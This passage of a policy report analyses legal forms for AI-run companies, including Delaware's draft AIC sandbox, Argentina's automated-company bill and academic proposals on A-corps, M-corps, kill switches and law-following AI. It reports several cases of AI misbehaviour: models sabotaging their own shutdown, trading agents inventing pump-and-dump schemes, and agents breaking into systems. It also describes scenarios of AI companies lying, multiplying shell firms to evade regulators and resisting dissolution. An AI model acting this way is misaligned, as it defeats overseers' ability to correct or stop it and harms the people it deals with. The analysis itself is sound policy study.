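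The draft has one chapter on the sandbox and another on the AIC. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, hopes to move the AIC chapter into permanent law if the tests go well, Spotlight Delaware reports. Several of the draft's best protections are in the sandbox chapter, so they would end with the sandbox unless legislators copied them into the AIC chapter.

### From application to dissolution

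Suppose a logistics group wants an AI to run its battery warehouse as an AIC. Only an entity formed in Delaware can apply, not an individual, so the group sets up a Delaware LLC. The LLC describes the business and the risks it poses to the public, lists any state rules it wants waived, explains how it would wind the test down, and proves that it and the future AIC have enough capital. It must also swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the AI agent.

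A committee of ten voting members decides whether to approve a company, normally within 30 days. The Secretary of State chairs it, and the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court have seats, though they can send someone else. Six of the ten are appointees whom the governor or the Secretary of State can remove at any time, and six votes are enough for approval. The committee cannot waive criminal or consumer protection law, and it can waive another agency's rule only if that agency agrees.

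After approval, the LLC forms the AIC and becomes its only member, or owner. A public certificate names the LLC, describes the AIC's purpose and states that an AI agent manages the business. The AIC's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for. The AI then runs the warehouse and must keep a signed record of every action it takes.

Before dealing with another business, the AIC must disclose who owns it, that the owner has liability protection, that Delaware does not endorse the test, when the test will end, and where to complain. The other business, by going ahead with a deal, accepts that Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, will hear any dispute.

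The sandbox chapter allows testing only with "counterparties", which it defines as entities. The warehouse could therefore store batteries for a retailer but not furniture for a family, and a shop like Andon Market, whose customers are individuals, could not take part. Excluding individuals probably protects consumers better than any disclosure would. But the neighbors whose buildings might burn are not counterparties either, so nobody has to tell them that an AI runs the warehouse, and they have no chance to refuse.

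Each test must finish within 24 months. The sandbox closes 30 months after it starts, so only companies admitted in the first six months could use the full period. The act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless legislators extend it. If the state takes the full six months it is allowed to start the sandbox, the sandbox would close just as the act expired, and the committee's final report would not be due until six months after that. Legislators might therefore have to decide on an extension before they know the results.

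The Secretary of State can also end a test early, by suspending it at once and ordering the AIC dissolved, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the owner has broken the law, is about to break it, or has gone beyond the approved business. Creditors and the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that has too little capital or has had no AI agent for 30 days. An AIC dissolves automatically if it loses its owner, and one AIC cannot own another. The draft therefore rules out AIC versions of the zero-member LLC and of Bayern's pair of companies that own each other.

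### What the AI knew and intended

Fraud and many other legal wrongs depend on what somebody knew or intended. When Argentina's bill appeared, Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) said the most delicate legal question about a company with no human operators was how to attribute will and liability to it, and how to prove either.

Section 81-103 of Delaware's draft deals fairly well with the problem of proving what an AI knew or intended. It presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen. If the warehouse's AI had a safety manual that warned against stacking batteries close together, the neighbors would not have to prove that it had the warning in mind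 that day or rely on its written reasoning, which is often incomplete.

The knowledge rule might be too broad. A model trained on much of the internet can derive a great many facts, so an AIC might be presumed to know the contents of every published study on battery fires. Defendants can usually rebut a presumption, but the draft does not specify what evidence would rebut this one.

Both presumptions apply to the AI, and the one about knowledge also applies to the company. Neither applies to the LLC that owns the company. The presumptions would help the neighbors win a judgment against the AIC, but they would not help them collect from the LLC.

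### When the owner has to pay

Under Section 81-303, an AIC alone is responsible for its debts. If the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the harm, the owner is not liable just because the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent. If the AIC had too little capital, the owner loses that protection, but the victims would still have to persuade a court that the owner should pay under ordinary rules.

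The owner is liable even for a well-funded AIC in two situations:

- it used the AIC to commit fraud or a willful violation of law;
- it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

The draft defines "willful" broadly, to include violations that the person should have recognized as illegal. The word "used" is a bigger obstacle to holding an owner liable. If the owner tells the AI to deceive suppliers, the owner is liable. If the AI starts deceiving them on its own because this raises profits, the AIC is liable, but the owner has arguably not "used" it. The owner then keeps any profits already paid out, unless it knew the payments left the company short of capital.

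Under the draft, the owner can still be held liable under other law for its own conduct. The neighbors could sue the LLC for negligence if it had chosen an AI that it knew mishandled batteries, but they would have to prove their case without the presumptions.

To be adequately capitalized, an AIC must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for what it does, and pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. Under the draft, the Secretary of State sets the minimum. Section 81-402 requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty.

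Taken literally, the duty to top up the AIC's capital would nearly abolish limited liability. Suppose the AIC has $1 million and no debts, the minimum is $500,000, and a fire leaves it owing the neighbors $10 million. It would need assets of more than $10.5 million to be adequately capitalized again, so the owner would have to add over $9.5 million. But section 81-303 protects owners from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" if that liability arises solely from being the owner. A court would have to decide which section prevails. The drafters probably meant the owner's protection to prevail, since the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz of the law firm Richards Layton & Finger, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection is the incentive for companies to take part.

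Even if the neighbors won that argument, their claim would be against the LLC. The LLC has to prove it has enough capital when it applies, but the draft does not require it to keep that capital afterward. The logistics group could put $3 million into the LLC, let it pass $1 million to the AIC, and take back the other $2 million once the committee had approved the test. That would recreate the judgment-proof problem at the LLC. The committee can attach conditions to an approval, so it could prevent this by requiring the parent group to guarantee the LLC's duty.

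### Whether anyone has to watch the AI

The draft defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention", so an owner who approved every decision might not have an AIC. The definition is reasonable for a test of autonomous companies, but it leaves any human oversight to other parts of the draft.

The obvious candidate is the "member representative", a human whom the owner designates to act on its behalf. The AIC's registered agent receives this person's contact details, and by accepting the post the representative agrees that Delaware courts have jurisdiction over them. The draft doesn't require the representative to supervise the AI, understand it or be able to stop it, so a nominee could do everything the post requires.

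The owner owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, which might include monitoring its manager. But only the owner can sue in the AIC's name, so the owner would ordinarily have to sue itself to enforce these duties. A bankruptcy trustee might bring the claim after the company had failed.

The draft requires a human to be generally present during business hours at the registered agent's office, so a victim can be confident of finding someone to serve with the lawsuit. It does not require anyone to be present at the warehouse.

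The sworn statement about terminating the AI comes closest to requiring effective control, but an owner could honestly swear it because canceling a subscription would stop the software, without having considered what would happen to a building full of batteries. The committee must decide whether the applicant has a sufficient plan to "test, monitor, assess, and terminate" the innovation, so it could insist on a stop test at the warehouse. The draft already requires the owner to manage the business for up to 30 days whenever the AIC has no AI agent, so having to show that it can do so would add little burden.

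The requirements for records are better. The owner must keep everything the AI received as input or produced as output in the ordinary course of business for at least two years after the test, compared with the EU's minimum of six months. An investigator could see what the AI had read as well as what it did. But the AI signs its own record of its actions, and nothing requires separate software or an outsider to hold a copy. Some claimants have three years to sue after an AIC announces its dissolution, so the owner may lawfully delete the evidence before they sue.

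It could also be hard to find out which AI was in charge. The operating agreement, which is private, must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training. The owner can change any of these without amending the agreement as long as the summary stays correct. If the summary describes the agent as "a large language model trained on commercial data", the owner could replace the model every month.

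### Confidential files and final decisions

In 2025 Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's work on the sandbox, promised a controlled environment with "regulators, and the public, involved from the start", GovTech reported. The draft involves the public very little. Records that companies submit to the committee are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and committee members must keep them confidential, though other agencies, auditors and grand juries can see them. The committee must publish a final report but need not publish anything earlier.

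Some secrecy is reasonable, because few companies would apply if their rivals could read their plans. It would be easy to publish the information that outsiders most need, such as serious incidents, the minimum capital and the rules waived for each company. The draft does not make clear whether the public could see even the list of waived rules.

The committee's rules also do not have to go through the state's normal procedures for regulations, and nobody can appeal when it approves, rejects or suspends a company. Neighbors who thought the committee had waived a fire rule too readily would have no ordinary way to challenge the waiver, although a court might still hear a constitutional claim.

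A lot therefore depends on the Secretary of State, who would chair the committee, appoint two of its members, set the minimum capital and decide when to suspend a company. Patibanda-Sanchez has also promoted the AIC as a source of income, so the official best placed to stop a bad test would have an interest in the program's success. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax. Company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of Delaware's revenue.

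### The dispute over Delaware's plan

Patibanda-Sanchez made the case for the draft in July with John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells legal AI. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), they argue that a ban on autonomous companies would fail and that a legal form would make them visible, traceable and accountable. If the United States does not offer such a form, they expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

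They also argue that an AIC gives victims a defined party to sue. It does, but so does an ordinary LLC, and courts already hold companies responsible for the software they use. The threat of moving offshore is somewhat credible for online businesses but much less so for a warehouse, which has to be near its customers.

The draft's main advantage over most accountability rules is that it lets a company be open about being run by AI. An AI-run corporation in Delaware today needs a human director, who may do nothing but sign documents. An AIC would not have to present a human as being in charge, and everyone who dealt with it could see from its name that AI ran it.

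It is less clear who would want an AIC. An ordinary LLC already has limited liability, with no minimum capital, no presumptions about what its AI knew and no duty to sign a record of every action. An AIC offers waivers and more certain protection from liability. Careless owners would probably stay with LLCs, so the sandbox would mostly attract careful ones and the state would learn little about the rest. There may also be too few AICs for the state to learn much. If 20 completed their tests without a serious accident, the true chance of a serious accident could still be as high as 14 percent per company, at 95 percent confidence.

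Norm Ai's part in the drafting is not fully public. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) traces the idea to a subcommittee and to a separate group that Patibanda-Sanchez had formed. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a public-private partnership, "led by Norm Ai", that is developing the framework for industry's involvement. The Innovation Attorney writes in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that the bill itself was drafted alongside Norm Ai. Companies commonly help write business law, and Delaware's corporate lawyers do so routinely. But Norm Ai sells AI for legal work and could gain customers from a statute that requires many records and disclosures, so the state should publish what the company contributed.

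James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on October 26 to request documents about safety assessments and industry involvement. He warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. TechSpot also reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the liability shield looks too generous and its supporters have not justified it well enough. The lack of a capital rule for owners supports Baker's criticism. The top-up duty weakens it, but only if courts enforce that duty.

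Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the draft bill as of November 19. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, expects legislators to consider it in 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it would impose a tax.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on May 29, 2026. The bill, only part of which concerns AI, would replace the country's general companies law, in force since 1972. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that the current law does not provide for a company without persons behind it, whether humans or companies that humans represent.

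Argentina's bill would let an "automated company" do business through AI agents or other autonomous software without having any employees, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. The company would have to put the word "Automated" in its name. President Javier Milei has promoted the change as the "non-human corporation", which suggests a company with no people in it, but a company without employees can still have owners and directors.

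The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes human shareholders as optional under the bill. Another company could be the shareholder instead. According to Marval, a company of any type could have a single owner, and one single-owner company could own a share in another. A long chain of such companies could make it hard to find the human at the end, as it can in Delaware.

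The automated company would be liable for its own debts. According to legal commentary cited by The Next Web, there would also be a "human floor", meaning that a director who configures or supervises the AI remains answerable for what it does. This rule is useful if courts also penalize directors who fail to supervise. Otherwise, a director would be safest neither configuring nor supervising the AI.

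The bill has a separate form for DAOs, and some accounts confuse the two. A DAO would need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. That liability would help someone who supplied the DAO's first servers and was never paid, but perhaps not someone the DAO injured two years later. The promoter could also have no savings. The DAO would need a human compliance officer as well where anti-money-laundering rules apply.

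The rest of the bill loosens controls. A company that stated no purpose could carry on any lawful activity, so a limit like Delaware's, which makes the owner liable for business outside the stated purpose, would have little effect. Companies could choose in their documents to have internal disputes arbitrated or decided under foreign law. Public registries could not add restrictions of their own, so an official who noticed one person fronting 500 automated companies might have no power to demand more information.

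### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari became the plan's best-known critic. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes his fear of highly successful corporations that lobby politicians and sue people in court even though "there is no human behind" them. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, an early limited liability company. Harari replied that the company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the colonial city the Dutch built at Jayakarta.

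Milei replied on June 18 in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). His historical argument is the stronger one, because the Dutch state had given the company power to wage war and make treaties, which no Argentine company would have.

His main argument is that legal personhood attaches a pool of assets to an activity, so that people have something to claim against. He reasons that this matters more if AI-run firms are riskier than others. The point is fair, but a company that uses AI can already hold assets, and those assets help claimants only if there are enough to cover their claims. Delaware's draft has a capital rule for this reason. Marval's summary mentions no such rule for automated companies.

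Milei also argues that Harari contradicts himself. Harari worries that an AI may behave recklessly because it cannot go to prison, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for it would be like death. Milei replies that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI, it has more at stake than a human executive and should be more careful.

The two worries are compatible. Fear of bankruptcy should make a healthy company cautious, as Milei expects, but it can make a failing one reckless. Suppose an AI-run company will certainly fail next month unless it wins a contract, and it can win only by lying about its safety record. If its only goal is to survive, even a one-in-ten chance of getting away with the lie is worth taking. An AI also might not regard bankruptcy as death, since another company could run the same software the next day.

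Brakel, who works for the Future of Life Institute, adds that a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm itself would avoid, and let the entity fail if things went wrong. As with an underfunded subsidiary, the objection is to limited liability without enough capital. It applies more strongly to Argentina's bill than to Delaware's. Brakel quotes Milei as accepting that letting AI use independent judgment "in unpredictable environments entails real risks".

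Argentina hopes to attract AI businesses from abroad, and other countries could not easily stop its automated companies from selling online to their residents. A worldwide ban could in principle solve this, but it would need the agreement of governments that earn money from registering companies. A company could also get around a ban on "non-human" corporations by appointing one human director with nothing to do.

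The bill does not appear to have become law. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended it in the Senate on June 24, saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Muñoz (2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*) reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill then stalled until the government's allies revived it in committee on August 11 (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Specialists were still giving the committee conflicting views that month (La Prensa, 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*).

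A separate bill in Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title includes "human responsibility", and it has provisions on identifying a company's real owners.

### The two designs compared

Delaware would make the owner responsible for keeping money in the company, while Argentina would rely more on directors and promoters. Delaware's approach suits harm that nobody at the company could have prevented, because the money is available whether or not anyone was at fault. Argentina's approach gives a particular human a reason to monitor the company. The two approaches could be combined. A Delaware committee could require the member representative to supervise the AI, and Argentina could set a minimum capital for automated companies.

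| | Delaware's draft | Argentina's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A new company form with an AI as its legal manager | Ordinary companies that can run without employees, and a separate DAO form |
| Permission to start | A committee approves each company | Part of the general company law; registries cannot add restrictions |
| Warning in the name | "AIC" | "Automated" |
| Business allowed | A stated purpose, excluding banking; customers must be entities during the test | Any lawful activity, if the company states no purpose |
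| Who may pay besides the company | The owner, if it fails to provide capital, uses the company for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or lets it exceed its purpose | A director who configures or supervises the AI; a DAO's promoter, for obligations at formation |
| Human with a duty to supervise | None named | Directors, if courts read their liability that way |
| How long it lasts | Tests of up to 24 months; the act expires after 36 | Permanent |
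| Latest known stage | Not yet introduced, November 2026 | Senate committee, August 2026 |

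## Aiming penalties at the AI-run company itself

Milei argues that an AI will run its company carefully because bankruptcy would be like death, and legal scholars have developed this argument further. Arbel and colleagues think the law should hold humans responsible where it can, but they think this will not be enough once AI agents act for long periods with little supervision. The AI-run company would then need something of its own to lose, and the AIs running it would have to act as though the loss mattered.

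### Tracing an act to a human, and to an AI

Their paper opens with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI agent speed up the home's internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's routers without permission. The logs show that something identifying itself as a version of Claude approved the route, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

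The investigators would want to know which human was behind the agent that approved the route, and which AI made the decision. Arbel and colleagues call the link to a human "thin identity" and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers. They use "thick identity" for identifying the AI itself as a lasting actor with consistent goals of its own. Thick identity is much harder to establish, because AIs can copy themselves, merge or switch to a different model halfway through a job.

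Thin identity is not enough, because punishing humans does not always work. The paper gives the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart may deserve to pay if it hired or supervised the employee badly, but if the law could punish only Walmart, it would miss the person who could most easily have prevented the deaths. An AI agent is in a similar position to the employee. It makes many decisions that its owner never sees, and monitoring them all could cost more than the agent saves.

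Punishing an AI requires thick identity, which the paper explains with twins named Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't stop her. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one deters neither, and Anna might even confess to Betty's crimes. The law has to treat the twins as two actors in the first case and as one in the second. Similarly, a fine deters an AI only if it falls on whatever has the goals behind the AI's actions.

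### How an A-corp would work

The A-corp is meant to provide both kinds of identity. It would work like this:

1. A human forms the company and discloses that they own it. Any later change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager. The key produces a certificate, which must accompany every legal act, such as signing a contract or spending the company's money.
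3. The manager issues more limited permissions to other AIs. One might be able to read network settings but not change them, and another might be able to spend up to $100.
4. A bank or supplier checks the certificate against a national registry in a fraction of a second. If the act goes beyond the AI's permissions, the check fails.

Web browsers already make billions of similar checks a day, so the technology is ordinary. Under the more unusual legal rule behind it, the law would recognize an AI only through its company, so an A-corp could not escape liability by claiming that one of its AIs had exceeded its job, as an employer sometimes can with a human employee. Owners would keep limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the form, but the proposal would let courts hold owners liable more easily if that arrangement proved too weak.

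This gives investigators a clear trail from a signed act back to a human owner, but it works much less well for acts that need no signature. A bank will ask for a certificate, but breaking into a badly secured router doesn't require one, so even the break-in in the paper's story might leave no trace of the company. According to the paper, without the certificate an A-corp has, "as far as law is concerned, done nothing." Taken literally, that would excuse the company from responsibility for a hack or a warehouse fire. A statute would need to add that an A-corp is also responsible for harm its AIs or equipment cause when no certificate is used.

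Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to use A-corps voluntarily. Pedestrians cannot choose which company's AI drives the car that hits them, and money launderers want to avoid checks. They would therefore eventually require AI agents to use an A-corp for economically significant acts. Businesses would have to verify the certificates, and those that failed to might share liability for the harm. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and driving. That seems a better place to start, because the full rule could require a household to form a company before its AI could buy groceries.

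The register of AI systems that Blycha and colleagues propose would also provide thin identity, and it wouldn't require A-corps, the companies designed for AIs to run. The extra complexity of A-corps is worthwhile only if penalties can deter an AI.

### Would an AI guard its company's money?

AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals. If they can hold these only through an A-corp, the AIs running one should avoid lawsuits that could cost it assets, and share control only with AIs whose goals match theirs. In the paper's example, a copy of Claude trying to book a flight to Istanbul would not give full control to a copy trying to book one to Copenhagen, but it might let that copy research car services to the airport.

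Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI, but Arbel and colleagues expect badly organized A-corps to waste their money and fail, leaving those that pursue consistent goals. Each surviving company would then be a stable actor, and nobody would have to look inside the AI to work out where one agent ends and another begins. The AI would only have to behave as though it were pursuing a goal, whether or not it was conscious or afraid.

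The argument depends on several premises, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

| What has to be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AIs pursue goals and change course when costs change | Fairly good; agents already work around obstacles |
| They treat legal penalties as costs | Some, from simulations |
| They remember the penalty | Mixed; Luna lost track of its own attendance policy |
| They can't get what they need outside the company | Doubtful |
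| They can tell which other AIs share their goals | Early research on whether models can report their own goals |
| Losing one company is a real loss to them | Little, and doubtful if copies run other companies |

As evidence for the second premise, Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. This shows that a model can take a penalty into account when someone spells it out, but an agent running a shop would have to notice by itself that a law applied. The paper also cites research in which AI agents trained to trade stocks responded to the profit incentive by developing "pump and dump" schemes, inflating a price before selling, although no human had asked them to.

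The premise about resources has a gap, because an AI could steal computing power or persuade a human to supply it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need a company of their own. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 Anthropic report titled *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*. If models can do this, an AI might not need a company's bank account to keep running. Arbel and colleagues reply that sellers of computing power would prefer customers whose contracts a court will enforce, so an escaped copy with no A-corp would struggle to buy any. This would not prevent theft.

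The human owner can also weaken the incentive by regularly withdrawing all the profits, because an AI with goals of its own then gains little by protecting the company's balance. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own projects, as a sort of salary, though most owners would probably find that alarming. An AI whose only goal is to make money for its owner wouldn't need a salary, because any fine would already set back that goal. The A-corp may therefore work best with AIs whose goals mostly match their owners' goals, but those AIs have the least need for a separate deterrent.

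An A-corp would also need to meet a capital or insurance requirement, because an underfunded one would have as little to lose as any other underfunded company.

### Deception and AI oligarchy

An AI might behave well for years while its company grows rich, then use the money to do something terrible. Arbel and colleagues reply that AIs with bad goals will seek resources in any case, and that a registered company holds those resources where a court can seize them. An AI prospering within the law also has more to lose by breaking it. Other A-corps that benefit from trade would have reason to help stop a rogue one, and the tools they develop to catch disloyal AIs might help humans monitor A-corps.

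This is a reasonable answer for ordinary crime. It is much weaker for an AI that expects to leave no court able to collect a fine, because the fine would not deter it. The paper's stated scope includes catastrophic one-time harms, but none of its replies deals with them directly. Other A-corps may not be much protection either, because if many of them run on the same model, they may share the rogue AI's goals.

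*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a broader case for giving AIs a stake in the legal system. It argues that human-level AIs will by default have goals that humans don't want. Humans and AIs might then each decide to disable the other first, even though both would do better in peace. Giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let the two sides trade, and a side that attacked would lose the gains from all future trade.

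A commenter on the forum post *Beyond Control: The Strategic Case for AI Rights* asked why AIs should trust rights that human legislators could repeal once AIs had wealth worth confiscating. A reply said that the paper models this possibility, and that after enough rounds of trade humans would lose more than they gained by confiscating the AIs' wealth. This argument holds only while each side has something the other wants. If AIs could eventually produce everything they need without humans, Salib and Goldstein would have a harder time explaining why AIs should stay peaceful.

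Successful A-corps might also come to control much of the economy. Critics fear this would speed up gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence without any single takeover. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, who may work less when taxes rise. Voters could also bar A-corps from critical sectors, or let them grow only if they had a good record.

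All of that assumes voters stay in charge. Hoel's *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026) warns that an AI running a company effectively inherits the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can separate. On that approach, an AI-run company could own property and face lawsuits without being allowed to fund campaigns. In the United States, such a limit would have to comply with *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which protects companies' independent political spending. In that case, the Supreme Court described corporations as associations of citizens, so a company with no people in it might have a weaker claim to this protection. But an A-corp has a human owner and could claim to speak for them.

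### A thousand sister companies

Hoel and Aguirre reach nearly the opposite conclusion about companies run by AI. An M-corp, with nobody to imprison, risks only a fine or dissolution, so it can break the law whenever that pays. If G is the gain from an offense, p the chance of a fine, F the size of the fine and A the assets that a court can reach, breaking the law pays when

G > p × min(F, A).

Suppose an illegal scheme would earn a company $300,000, which it keeps even if a court fines it, and the chance of a fine is 20 percent. The human in the first row owns and manages the company, would go to prison if it were fined, and would pay $2 million to avoid prison.

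| Who is deciding | Expected penalty | Expected profit from the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A human, facing a $1 million fine and prison | $600,000 | −$300,000 |
| An M-corp that can pay a $1 million fine | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| An M-corp that can pay a $2 million fine | $400,000 | −$100,000 |
| An M-corp with only $100,000 in reach, whatever the fine | $20,000 | $280,000 |

The first row overstates the deterrent for human-run companies, because executives seldom go to prison. If the chance of prison were 1 percent, the human's expected penalty would fall to $220,000 and the scheme would be profitable for them too. Fines can still deter an M-corp that treats them as a cost, because any fine above $1.5 million would make this scheme unprofitable for a company that could pay it. But no fine would deter the company in the last row, which would lose only $100,000 even if detection were certain.

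An M-corp could deliberately put itself in the last row. Markovic describes a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker operates many fake identities, except that the M-corps are real companies with the right to sue.

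Human fraudsters already do this on a smaller scale, and existing laws partly address it. Courts can reverse transfers that a company made to cheat its creditors. British law can make directors personally liable for a new company's debts if they reuse a failed company's name. But the British rule depends on there being a human director, and reversing transfers takes time and lawyers. If it costs $500 to form a company and $50,000 to recover money from one, a group could form 100 companies for $50,000, and pursuing them all would cost the regulator $5 million.

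Arbel and colleagues doubt that AIs would multiply A-corps in this way. They expect registration and capital costs to discourage it, and point out that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T would need people to administer that many subsidiaries, while an AI could do it without them. Zucca's analysis also suggests that splitting can pay even where every company must hold some capital.

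Fining one A-corp may do little to deter the AI running it if copies of that AI run its sister companies and share the same goals, because each copy would be happy for any of the companies to succeed. There is some evidence that models might treat their copies this way. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies.

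If they are right, dissolving one company in a thousand would hardly affect such a model. Courts would have to penalize the whole group, which would require proving that the same AI ran all of it. The A-corp was supposed to avoid this thick identity problem.

The two camps agree more on practical measures. Besides control by a natural person, Hoel and Aguirre want a national registry that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor. They also suggest that stricter international standards against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks. Arbel and colleagues want human owners, a registry, and checks on anyone seeking access to American markets or computing power. Either plan would make it hard for an anonymous Marshall Islands company to open an account in New York. Legislators could adopt the registry and the bank checks now without deciding whether an AI can be deterred.

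### Dissolving the company

A government can also shut the company down instead of fining it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, point out that governments create companies and can dissolve them, so every AI-run company already has a legal off-switch. They think this would be difficult only if the law someday recognizes some AIs as natural persons, whose basic rights no government can revoke. Even then, they argue, American law would nearly always allow a reversible suspension that saved the AI's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and current state, much as it allows quarantine, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

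Dissolving a company can be difficult and slow. In Delaware, the attorney general has to persuade the Court of Chancery that the corporation has abused its powers. In 2022, a New York judge refused to let that state's attorney general seek the dissolution of the National Rifle Association, despite allegations that its leaders had diverted millions of dollars. Even after dissolution, a Delaware corporation continues to exist for at least three years to settle its affairs. A group of AI-run companies could prolong every stage by using AI lawyers that work around the clock.

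An A-corp registry could make the switch much faster. If a court suspended a company's certificate, banks and suppliers would reject its transactions almost immediately, and the court could restore the certificate if the company won its case. Blycha and colleagues include a similar power, a "legal kill switch" that revokes an AI agent's authority. But either power would remove only legal authority. The software would keep running until someone turned off the computers, and it could still act wherever nobody checked a certificate.

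Dissolution therefore depends on the AI accepting the order or on humans having the means to enforce it. The A-corp could make acceptance less likely. Arbel and colleagues suggest training AIs as whole A-corps, and expect competition to favor AIs whose goals concern their own company. An AI that treats its company's survival as its own should take fines seriously, but it also has a reason to resist dissolution. The concern for the company that deterrence requires also makes dissolution less safe as an off-switch.

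Suspension might reduce this conflict, since an AI that expects to run again has less to fear. Alexander and Simon also argue that an AI with rights may cooperate more readily, and that filing paperwork against a cooperative system could be easier than switching off one that resists. Their argument is plausible for an AI that trusts the courts to restart it, but an AI whose goals the court found dangerous would have good reason to expect to stay switched off.

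### Building AIs that refuse to break the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues take a more preventive approach in *Law-Following AI* (2025). *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes their proposal that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal acts, even when those acts would benefit the people the agents work for. The argument is that the law of agency assumes human agents have their own duty to obey the law, which stops employers from profiting by having their staff do the harm. Replacing staff with obedient software removes this protection because no employee is left to refuse an illegal order. Law-following AI would restore some of it.

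The approach works even if the company has no money. It also deals with copying better than fines do, because a developer could build the refusals into a model once and they would apply in every company that used it, including a thousand sister companies in the Marshall Islands. The approach is much weaker for models that anyone can download and alter. Arbel and colleagues note that someone has already published a version of an OpenAI model with most of its safeguards removed.

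Even an AI that obeys every law could do harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when humans do them but damaging at an AI's speed and scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around rules meant to stop humans from manipulating markets.

An AI also needs accurate facts to know whether an act is illegal. The Claude models that broke into other organizations' systems had been told they were in a simulation, where breaking in would have been lawful. An owner planning a fraud could tell the AI that its customers were fictional, or split the work among several AIs so that each saw only a lawful part. The company could then truthfully say it used law-following AI throughout.

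This route depends on technical alignment more directly than dissolution does, because the goal developers would have to instill is obeying the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes "legal alignment" as an emerging field that asks whether and why AI agents should be law-abiding. It also notes that society has not rejected autonomous agents for want of credible ways to make them safe, as was once predicted. So developers can't assume customers will insist on law-following models.

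Developers already train models to refuse many illegal requests, with some success. It is harder to show that a model will still refuse when it runs a company for months and doesn't suspect a test. Penalties on the company could help even if the AI ignores them, because an owner with a substantial investment in an A-corp loses money when the company is penalized for the AI's lawbreaking. That gives the owner a reason to pay more for a model that reliably refuses.

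## Public agencies whose decisions are made by AI

Fines deter a company mainly because its owners lose money, but a benefits agency has no owners. If a court orders the agency to compensate people, taxpayers pay, and the officials who chose the software usually lose nothing. The threat of paying therefore does less to prevent harm than it would at a company, though victims can expect to be paid because the state rarely runs out of money.

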